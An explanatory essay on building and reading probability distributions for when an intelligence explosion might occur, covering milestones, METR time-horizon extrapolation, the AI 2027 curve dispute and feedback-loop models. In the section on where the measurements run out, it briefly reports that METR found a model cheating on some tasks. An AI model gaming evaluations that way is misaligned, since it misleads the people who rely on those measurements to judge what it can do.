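# Forecasting when an intelligence explosion might occur: building and scoring probability distributions over dates

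## What is being forecast, and what an interval says

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. Advances that would have taken years would then take months or less. Nobody has observed one, and the evidence is far too weak to fix a date, so careful forecasters spread their probability over many dates. Readers need to know which event is being forecast and what the range around the date means, and people who quote these forecasts often get one or the other wrong.

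### The event

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, this machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. The process has to repeat, which Good left implicit and Ord (2026) spells out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Each system has to build a successor that is better than itself at AI research in particular.

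Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Today's forecasters would say his median was before 2001, though he gave no range.

In the more recent *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration, caused by AI, "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". They argue that preliminary evidence suggests one is possible. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Good started from a level of ability, a machine more intelligent than any person, whereas the newer definition depends on speed, measured against the pace that AI research would otherwise have kept.

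There is no agreed threshold for how fast progress must be to count as an intelligence explosion. At three times the normal pace, three years of advances take one year, which few people would call an explosion. At ten times the pace, one year of advances takes about five weeks, which clearly fits the definition. Speeds between those two are a grey area. Chan and colleagues say in a note that pinning an explosion down precisely is "tricky", and they leave the job to future work. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, call any cut-off "fairly arbitrary" and decline to set one. They also count a case that some readers would leave out, in which AI replaces the human researchers and progress jumps to a much higher rate but then stays at that rate.

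Two related terms are easily confused with "intelligence explosion". "Recursive self-improvement", as Ord uses it, covers any AI contribution to building better AI, even when the gains fizzle out, so its presence does not mean that an explosion has begun. A "singularity", in the mathematical sense, is a point in time at which a modelled quantity goes to infinity. Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes this will literally happen, and most modellers expect their equations to stop fitting reality some time before that point.

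It also matters which research the AI systems take over. Davidson and colleagues separate three feedback loops. AI can improve software, where the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model. It can improve chip designs, where it takes many months for new designs to reach the factories and for the new chips to accumulate. AI and robots can also build more chips, which requires new factories and takes years. Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to start first and to have the most potential to be sudden, and Chan and colleagues also concentrate on it. But if better software alone can't cause an explosion, the slower loops might still cause one later. Two people with the same expectations can therefore give very different dates for "an intelligence explosion" if one of them is dating only the software version.

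### Milestones in place of a date

An intelligence explosion is a process with no natural start date. Davidson and colleagues, for example, define the period in which AI takes over the research as starting when an extra 1% of AI labour adds a tenth as much to the pace of progress as an extra 1% of human labour, and ending when that ratio passes nine-tenths. They call both cut-offs arbitrary and think the transition could take anywhere from months to decades.

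So forecasters date milestones, meaning levels of ability or impact that somebody could at least try to check. The first five rows below come from *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It has the most finely divided set of milestones. The last two rows come from surveys of researchers and from older forecasting work.

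| Milestone | What it requires | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI good enough that a leading developer would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Before an explosion |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI | At the threshold: the research no longer needs people |
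| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | AI whose lead over a developer's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one | During an explosion |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | During an explosion |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Late in an explosion |
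| High-level machine intelligence | Machines that outperform people at every task without human help | Probably after an explosion, if there is one |
| Transformative AI | AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution | Usually after, because effects take time to spread |

The table follows the order of events in the AI Futures Project's model, but the real order could differ. Chan and colleagues' definition requires only enough acceleration, so a company that had automated most of its research might meet it before reaching SAR. A company could also reach SAR without an explosion following. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the step from SAR to superintelligence takes months, while in others the acceleration fades until more computing power becomes available. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gave a 30% chance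 that superintelligence would follow AC within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three, leaving a 40% chance that it would take longer or never happen. A date for AC is therefore a poor estimate of the date of an explosion, though people often treat the two as the same.

The last two rows are looser still, because neither refers to AI research. Someone could expect transformative AI from decades of steady progress and think an explosion impossible. Most people who expect an explosion see the transformation as its consequence. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably squeeze decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

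Small changes in how a milestone is worded can move a forecast by decades. According to the AI Futures Project, a 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and a median of 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. These medians are 69 years apart, even though the first milestone seems to imply the second, or nearly so. This gap is a good reason to check which milestone each forecast uses before comparing them.

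### Percentiles, the median and the mode

Once the milestone is settled, the forecast is a curve that gives, for each date, the cumulative probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. The curve can rise or stay level as the dates get later, but it cannot fall.

Percentiles are points on this curve. The 10th percentile is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 10%, and the median is the date at which it reaches 50%. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so the forecaster gives a 10% chance that the milestone arrives before the interval and a 10% chance that it arrives after the interval or never.

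The mode is the single most likely date, where the cumulative curve is steepest. Press coverage of AI forecasts has confused it with the median, and the worked example below illustrates how far apart the two can be.

Researchers can get such a curve from a person by naming a year and asking for the probability, or by naming a probability and asking for the year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the AI Futures Project reports that the 2023 survey found that answers depended heavily on which one researchers asked. A median from one survey and a probability from another may therefore differ only because the surveys asked the question differently.

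Lifland's forecast for AC at the end of December 2025 had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085. He has since revised it, but the shape is typical. The interval extends five years before the median and more than fifty years after it, so a symmetric margin around 2032 would describe it very badly. The late side is longer because a milestone cannot arrive in the past but can be delayed almost without limit.

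### What "confidence interval" can mean

People in this field tend to call any range of dates a "confidence interval". The term has a narrower meaning in statistics, and the difference matters in practice.

Suppose a statistician plots some measure of AI ability against time, fits a straight line and reports a 95% confidence interval for its slope. The 95% describes the reliability of the method. If a straight line were the right description and we could repeatedly draw new data of the same kind, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true slope. The statistician can then extend the line until it crosses some threshold and turn the uncertainty about the slope into a range of dates.

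That range assumes the trend will continue in a straight line. It leaves out the chance that the trend will bend, that the threshold is in the wrong place, or that the measure has little to do with the milestone. More data points will usually narrow the interval without reducing these doubts.

A forecaster's interval states a belief about the event. Someone whose 80% interval for a milestone runs from 2028 to 2050 gives a 20% chance that it falls outside those dates, and that 20% has to cover every way of being wrong, including the possibility that the forecaster's favourite model is no good. Statisticians who treat probability as a degree of belief call this a "credible interval". Chan and colleagues use the term when they quote estimates of how strongly extra research effort improves AI software, and the narrowest of their three 90% credible intervals runs from about 0.7 to 2.1. But a credible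 interval for one quantity inside a model depends on the model, so it too can be narrower than the range of uncertainty a sensible person should have about the date.

Lifland's forecast shows how large the correction can be. With his inputs, the AI Futures Project's model gave a median for AC of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile to 2085, chiefly to allow for unknown faults in the model and for shortages of training data that it did not represent. A reader who took the model's output for his forecast would place his 90th percentile 23 years too early. Published intervals often lack this kind of adjustment, so it is worth checking whether one has been made.

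### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster believes that the number of years until some milestone follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. This shape suits waiting times because they cannot be negative and people tend to be unsure about them by a factor ("it could take four times as long") more than by a fixed number of years. Two percentiles determine the whole distribution. Suppose the median is 6 years and the 90th percentile is 24 years.

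The curve is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, so if the 90th percentile is four times the median, the 10th percentile is a quarter of the median, or 1.5 years.

The mode of a lognormal distribution equals the median multiplied by e^(−σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The 90th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations above its centre, so σ is ln(4) / 1.28, or about 1.08. The mode is therefore 6 × 0.31, or about 1.9 years.

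Measured from the start of 2027, the forecaster's 80% interval runs from the middle of 2028 to the start of 2051, with the median at the start of 2033 and the mode in late 2028. These figures all describe the same forecast. Late 2028 is the single most likely time for the milestone to arrive, yet the forecaster puts the chance that it will have arrived by then at only 14%. Even the most likely twelve months contain just 11% of the probability. A headline that gave 2028 as "the predicted date" would correctly report the mode but mislead nearly everyone who read it.

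Another weakness of the mode is that it depends on how one measures time. If the forecaster draws the same distribution on a logarithmic time axis, the peak is at 6 years. The percentiles are the same on either axis, which is a good technical reason to prefer them.

The median can also move later when the forecaster has learned nothing except that the milestone has not arrived yet. If two years pass without it, the forecaster has to remove the 15% of probability assigned to those years and spread it over the later dates. This moves the median from 6 years after the original starting point to about 7.4.

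### The chance of "never"

So far the example assumes that the milestone is certain to arrive eventually, but it may be impossible, people may decide not to pursue it, or a catastrophe may end the attempt. Suppose the forecaster puts 10% on "never" and spreads the other 90% over dates in the same proportions as before.

| | Certain to arrive | 10% chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |
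| Most likely date (mode) | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |
| Median | 6 years | 7.0 years |
| 80th percentile | 14.9 years | 22.5 years |
| 90th percentile | 24 years | none |

The lower end of the interval hardly moves and the median shifts by a year, but the 90th percentile no longer exists. The cumulative probability now approaches 90% without reaching it, so there is no date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is 90% likely to have arrived, and the 80% interval has no upper end. With a 5% chance of "never", the 90th percentile would still exist, at about 35 years. Any chance of "never" makes the average waiting time infinite, which is one reason forecasters in this field report medians.

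Published forecasts treat the possibility that the milestone never arrives in different ways. Some give percentiles only for the case in which it does arrive, which changes the median in the example from 7 years to 6. Others state how much probability remains after some distant year. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts for the AI Futures Project, gave a 6% probability that even in 2050 there would be no AI able to do almost everything. That 6% includes both arrival after 2050 and no arrival at all, which he did not need to separate.

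"Never" deserves much more weight for the explosion itself than for the milestones before it. A forecaster might give a 90% chance that SAR will ever arrive and a 50% chance that an explosion would follow it, and see no other route to one. The chance that an explosion ever happens is then 45%, which is too low for the forecaster to have a median date for it. The same forecaster can consistently have a median date for SAR in the early 2030s. This position is common and easy to misreport.

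Forecasters can produce such a curve in several ways. The simplest is to extend a measured trend, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, until it reaches the level that seems to correspond to a milestone. Some forecasters build a model of the feedback loop between AI and AI research and run it many times with different inputs. An older approach starts from the computing power of the human brain, or from base rates, meaning how often comparable breakthroughs have happened. Surveys, expert panels and prediction markets pool the judgements of many people. Scenarios and other conditional forecasts give dates that hold only if the stated assumptions do.

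## Extending a measured trend

Forecasters who predict a milestone's date by extending a measured trend mostly use the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes these measurements along with its data and analysis code, so anyone can redo the calculation.

The method is crude, but it requires few estimates. Someone who models AI progress in detail has to estimate how much of it comes from computing power, better algorithms and better data, and how fast each will grow. The trend already includes their combined effect, so extending it requires only the present level, the growth rate and the level required. Because the growth is exponential, even large errors in the two levels change the forecast date by a limited amount. If task lengths double every four months, overstating today's level tenfold makes the forecast date only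 13 months too early.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses 170 tasks that take a software developer from about a second up to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer can score every task.

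To find out how long each task takes, the researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, over more than 800 attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, although the researchers had to estimate 21 of the lengths themselves. They then ran each AI system about eight times on each task and counted every run as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and a logistic curve describes the decline:

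P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the system's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its probability of success is one half), and β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% probability of success. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

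*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of results, explains that AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a system works alone for two hours. Nor does it mean that the system has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

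When Kwa and colleagues plotted horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates, the points fell close to a straight line. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling about every seven months. Growth has since been faster. METR (2026) published new estimates in January from a larger set of tasks, and based on these, the essay *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) were more cautious in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, where Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland cut his from 5.5 months to 4.5.

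### From a trend to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the date follows from one line of arithmetic:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings that remain. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. If a milestone requires a horizon of one work-month (167 hours), that is 10.4 times 16 hours, which takes 3.4 doublings. One work-year (2,000 hours) is 125 times 16 hours and takes 7 doublings.

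| Doubling time | One work-month (167 hours) | One work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 |

The dates span a little over three years. The seven-month row uses the average rate since 2019, the four-month row is close to recent estimates, and the three-month row allows for some further acceleration. Since 16 hours is a lower bound, all six dates may be too late. If the true figure was 32 hours, each date would come one doubling time earlier.

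Extrapolating at the seven-month rate from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 gives about five and a half hours by March 2026, a third of what METR measured. Using that row today means assuming that growth will slow down.

### Where the measurements run out

METR could give only a lower bound for Mythos Preview because its test suite had too few hard tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a system solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half.

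This makes the starting point of the extrapolation very uncertain. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months at four months per doubling.

Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, so its measured horizon depended on how METR scored those runs. Metavert reports a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

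The newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about one work week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

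With a 40-hour work week, one work-month is 2.1 doublings from Astra's level at its release in September 2026, and one work-year is 5.6. At 3.6 months per doubling, the trend reaches them in April 2027 and May 2028. These dates are close to those in the four-month row of the table, so the trend has held for the longer tasks and its dates have changed little. The comparison is rough because the two starting points come from different sets of tasks and the later one is second-hand.

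### Error in the fit

A confidence interval for the slope covers only the error in the fit, which is often smaller than the uncertainty about which curve and threshold to use.

Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240. They found the interval by redrawing the task families, tasks and runs at random 10,000 times and recalculating the doubling time for each draw. They trusted the slope of the line more than any single model's horizon. If the tasks in the suite happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which raises the whole line without changing its slope much.

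Starting from a 16-hour horizon, the interval gives dates from May 2029 to October 2030 for meeting the work-year requirement. But the four-month rate gives July 2028, well before that range, and horizons have grown at about that rate or faster since 2024. The interval assumes a constant growth rate, which does not seem to have held. Kwa and colleagues saw signs of this at the time, when models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days.

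A more recent calculation has the same limit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to estimate when models will reach time horizons of a workday, a work week, a work month and a work year. Its bands run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the dates obtained by resampling the models 10,000 times. The paper notes that these bands reflect variation across the chosen models but not uncertainty about METR's sample of tasks. It also presents the dates as conditional on the fitted trend continuing.

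### The choice of curve

A straight line on METR's chart means exponential growth. Horizons could also grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last, or the growth could level off. Suppose the next doubling, from 16 hours, takes four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, the horizon reaches one work-year (2,000 hours) in July 2028. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the date is December 2027, and if each takes 10% longer, it is May 2029. If the trend hits a ceiling below 2,000 hours, the horizon never reaches a work-year.

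METR defends the exponential curve because, for models released between 2019 and March 2025, it fitted the data much better than a straight line on an ordinary scale or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects the logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. This is a good reason not to fit an S-curve, but it doesn't make a ceiling unlikely.

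Growth may also slow without stopping. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that it will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Spending on it can't keep multiplying quickly after that, because a company can quickly multiply a small part of its budget but not a large part. The November measurements show no slowdown yet, though the predicted period does not end for another year.

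Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years probably overstates how much they improved. This does not apply to the later growth. The old task suite could not show how difficulty changes beyond 16 hours, which is the range that forecasts extrapolate into.

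### A curve that fixed the answer

A dispute over one well-known forecast centred on the choice of curve. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, along with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. The superhuman coder milestone was a forerunner of the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. One of the model's two methods started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and extended the trend to a required horizon. The forecasters drew most inputs at random from ranges and ran the model many times. They gave a weight of 40 to 45% to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and most of the remaining weight to an exponential curve. With either curve, they also added a speed-up from AI's help with research.

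A computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym objected that the faster-than-exponential curve by itself largely determined the forecast. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, then n doublings take T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1, which is always less than 10T. With T at 4.5 months, the horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of its starting length or the length the milestone requires.

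The table shows how much this matters, before counting the additional speed-up from AI's help. The two requirements are the central estimates of the project's forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic (1.5 months) and Eli Lifland (ten years). The one-second start is deliberately absurd and is included as a test.

| Starting horizon and curve | Months to a horizon of 1.5 work-months | Months to a horizon of 10 work-years |
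|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, constant doubling time | 45 | 73 |
| 15 minutes, each doubling 10% shorter | 29 | 37 |
| 1 second, constant doubling time | 89 | 117 |
| 1 second, each doubling 10% shorter | 39 | 42 |

With a constant doubling time, the disagreement between the two forecasters makes a difference of 28 months. On the accelerating curve, the difference is 8 months. Starting from systems with horizons 900 times shorter adds only 5 to 10 months. In a more extreme test, a Reddit user lowered the full model's starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

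The forecasters defended the curve mainly by arguing that people need fewer new skills to go from one-month to two-month projects than from one-day to two-day ones. The physicist doubted that this applies to AI systems, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. He also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's data. Both fitted equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

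Lifland replied to another critic with a similar objection that a model whose median shifted from 2027 to 2035 was hardly insensitive. He accepted, though, that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very short. If AI had really been that weak, he would have put much less weight on such a steep curve, so the model's settings made sense only for the horizon AI had at the time. He still thought it reasonable to give substantial probability to a curve that runs to infinity. In a revised model he let the 10% figure vary, and the median for his preferred method moved to 2030.

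His reply addresses the nanosecond test, which a forecasting model doesn't need to pass, but not the 10% figure. That figure had little evidence behind it, and it moved the date more than the present state of AI or the requirement for the milestone did. A forecaster may make such an assumption, but should report it next to the headline date, along with the date that results without it.

### The choice of threshold

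The required horizon is also a judgement, because METR measures performance on tasks while the milestones concern jobs. Jurkovic's and Lifland's estimates differed by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that he had cut his requirement for AC from an 80% horizon of three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that brings the date forward by about six months. This change and the faster doubling time helped move his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028.

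Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the forecast date 8 to 10 months later. The 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so the trend needs another 2 to 2.6 doublings to reach the same length.

The forecast also depends on whose working time is counted. Kwa and colleagues tested AI systems on a few real jobs from METR's own code base and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI systems succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict. If a milestone requires AI to do a year of an experienced employee's work, that could mean 5 to 18 years on METR's scale, which would make the forecast date 9 to 17 months later.

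These corrections are constant factors, so they delay the date without changing the trend. More fundamentally, Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart can't tell us much about the automation of real work, because METR's tasks are too artificial and its human testers are too few and too unrepresentative. METR's own evidence partly supports him. Kwa and colleagues found that AI does worse on "messier" tasks, such as those that are new or take place in a changing environment. But they also found similar growth on the messier and tidier halves of the suite, which suggests that AI is less capable at messy work but is not improving more slowly. This is only partly reassuring, because even the messier tasks were suitable for automatic scoring.

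The November update included work that requires more judgement. Newsroom America reports that AI systems designed new evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real research work at OpenAI have grown much more slowly than METR's trend. If he is right, correcting the threshold by a constant won't fix the forecast, because the forecaster is extending the wrong trend.

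Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list the threshold among the "huge weaknesses" of their approach. They are not sure that any finite time horizon corresponds to AC.

### Extrapolating uplift and revenue

Their remedy was to look for a measure with a more natural finishing line. The one they like best is coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading AI companies. They extrapolate uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help at all and only the excess can start near zero and grow exponentially. The formula becomes:

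date = start + doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

Each input has some evidence behind it. For the present uplift, a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because engineers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. The staff surveys suggested that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because the newest model in the survey was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five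 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. The required uplift comes from the project's larger model, which gives a median of 32. The forecasters reduced it because AI can complete coding tasks even if it does them less efficiently than people.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Inputs | Date for AC |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
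| Present uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The threshold now makes little difference, which is an improvement over time horizons. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by only four months. However, much of the uncertainty is now in the starting point. Uplift is harder to measure than performance on a fixed set of tasks, and the two studies that Lifland and colleagues cite imply dates 20 months apart. Staff surveys are also a weak basis for a trend. If people always exaggerate by the same factor, the measured growth rate is unaffected, but if enthusiasm for AI has been rising, some of the measured growth reflects that enthusiasm instead of greater uplift.

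The other new method uses the revenue of AI companies. The forecaster estimates how much revenue would accompany AC, then uses revenue growth to estimate when AI will be good enough. Revenue has the advantage that customers pay for usefulness in real work, not for benchmark scores. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold each year and had passed $10 billion. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt new products, and coding is only part of what they buy. The trend also can't last long, since another two years of tenfold growth from $10 billion would bring one company to $1 trillion a year.

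Lifland and colleagues found that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave "quite similar" dates for AC, which they took as a somewhat encouraging sign. The agreement is only modestly encouraging, because the same people chose the inputs for all three forecasts and all three measures rose during the same few years of rapid progress. If that progress slows, all three forecast dates will probably be too early.

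Their final forecasts, which assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, combine the methods with each author's own weights and further judgement. In August 2026 the 80% intervals for AC were as follows:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
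| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The 10th percentiles are within five months of one another and the medians within 26 months, but the 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. All three forecasters had the same measurements. They disagree most about how long the milestone could take if the trends fail, which they cannot estimate by extending the trends.

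## Modelling the feedback loop

People did nearly all the research that produced the trends forecasters extrapolate. An intelligence explosion begins when AI takes over that research, so the trends may stop holding just before the event forecasters want to date. Some forecasters therefore model the feedback loop itself, in which better AI does more research, which produces better AI.

A little algebra supports them. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and let E be all the research effort spent so far. Suppose S grows as a power of E:

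S ∝ E^r

Here r measures the returns to software research, as the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. While people do the research, effort grows because companies hire more of them. If cumulative effort doubles every year, efficiency doubles r times a year, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart for any value of r. We therefore can't tell whether r is 0.7 or 2 from the fact that the line is straight. Once AI does the research, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r.

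### What happens when AI supplies the effort

Suppose AI has taken over all the research and the company's stock of chips stays fixed. When software efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so it gets twice as much research effort per month. But further improvements also become harder to find. By the definition of r, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of efficiency, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. A workforce twice the size has to do 2^(1/r) times the work, which gives

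length of a doubling / length of the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^−(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, this ratio is below 1, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, which equals the length of the first doubling divided by (1 − ratio). If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table uses a first doubling time of six months.

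| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | Time for endlessly many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months | 55 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | never |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years | never |

The table is useful for showing whether progress keeps accelerating, but the infinite growth in the first two rows need not be taken literally. Software can only become so efficient, and a shortage of chips for experiments might slow progress long before it reaches that limit. With r at 2 or 1.2, progress keeps accelerating until something outside the formula stops it. With r at 0.7, there is no explosion even though AI has replaced every researcher.

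The arithmetic is the same as in the dispute over *AI 2027*, where it was an assumption about the trend that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Here the shortening follows from r, and a 10% shortening corresponds to an r of about 1.18.

### Why the forecast can have two humps

The outcome changes sharply at r = 1, and the evidence doesn't show which side of 1 the true value is on. The narrowest interval that Chan and colleagues quote, from about 0.7 to 2.1, includes both sides. Suppose a forecaster treats it as a 90% interval, gives r a lognormal distribution and keeps the six-month first doubling. There is then a 53% chance that the doublings run away within five years of AI taking over the research, a 19% chance that they run away later, and a 28% chance that they never do. A runaway takes more than ten years only if r is in the narrow range between 1 and 1.08.

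The distribution therefore has one peak in the first few years and another at "never". Its median, a little over four years, does not show the second peak and is sensitive to the range chosen for r. Moving the centre of that range from 1.2 to 1 would raise the chance of "never" to 50%, and there would be no median date.

In reality, companies keep buying chips, so progress continues even when r is below 1, and much of the second hump moves from "never" to dates a decade or more away. Models that include the growth of computing power therefore tend to give smoother distributions.

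### Davidson's compute-centric model

Today's models build on an earlier one by Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) presents his findings from that earlier model. The model's central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by software efficiency. A company can raise its effective compute by using more chips or finding better methods.

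Davidson divided research on AI software and on chips into many tasks. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of them, which speeds up the research and raises effective compute further. Returns diminish because each improvement makes the next one harder to find, an assumption taken from a growth model that economists use. The loop ends at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defined as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

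The model needs values for the effective compute required for AGI and for the gap between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them. Nobody knows these values, so Davidson gave each input a range. The research institute Epoch AI wrote the code and summarised 10,000 runs of the model, each with its own random inputs (Epoch AI, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*).

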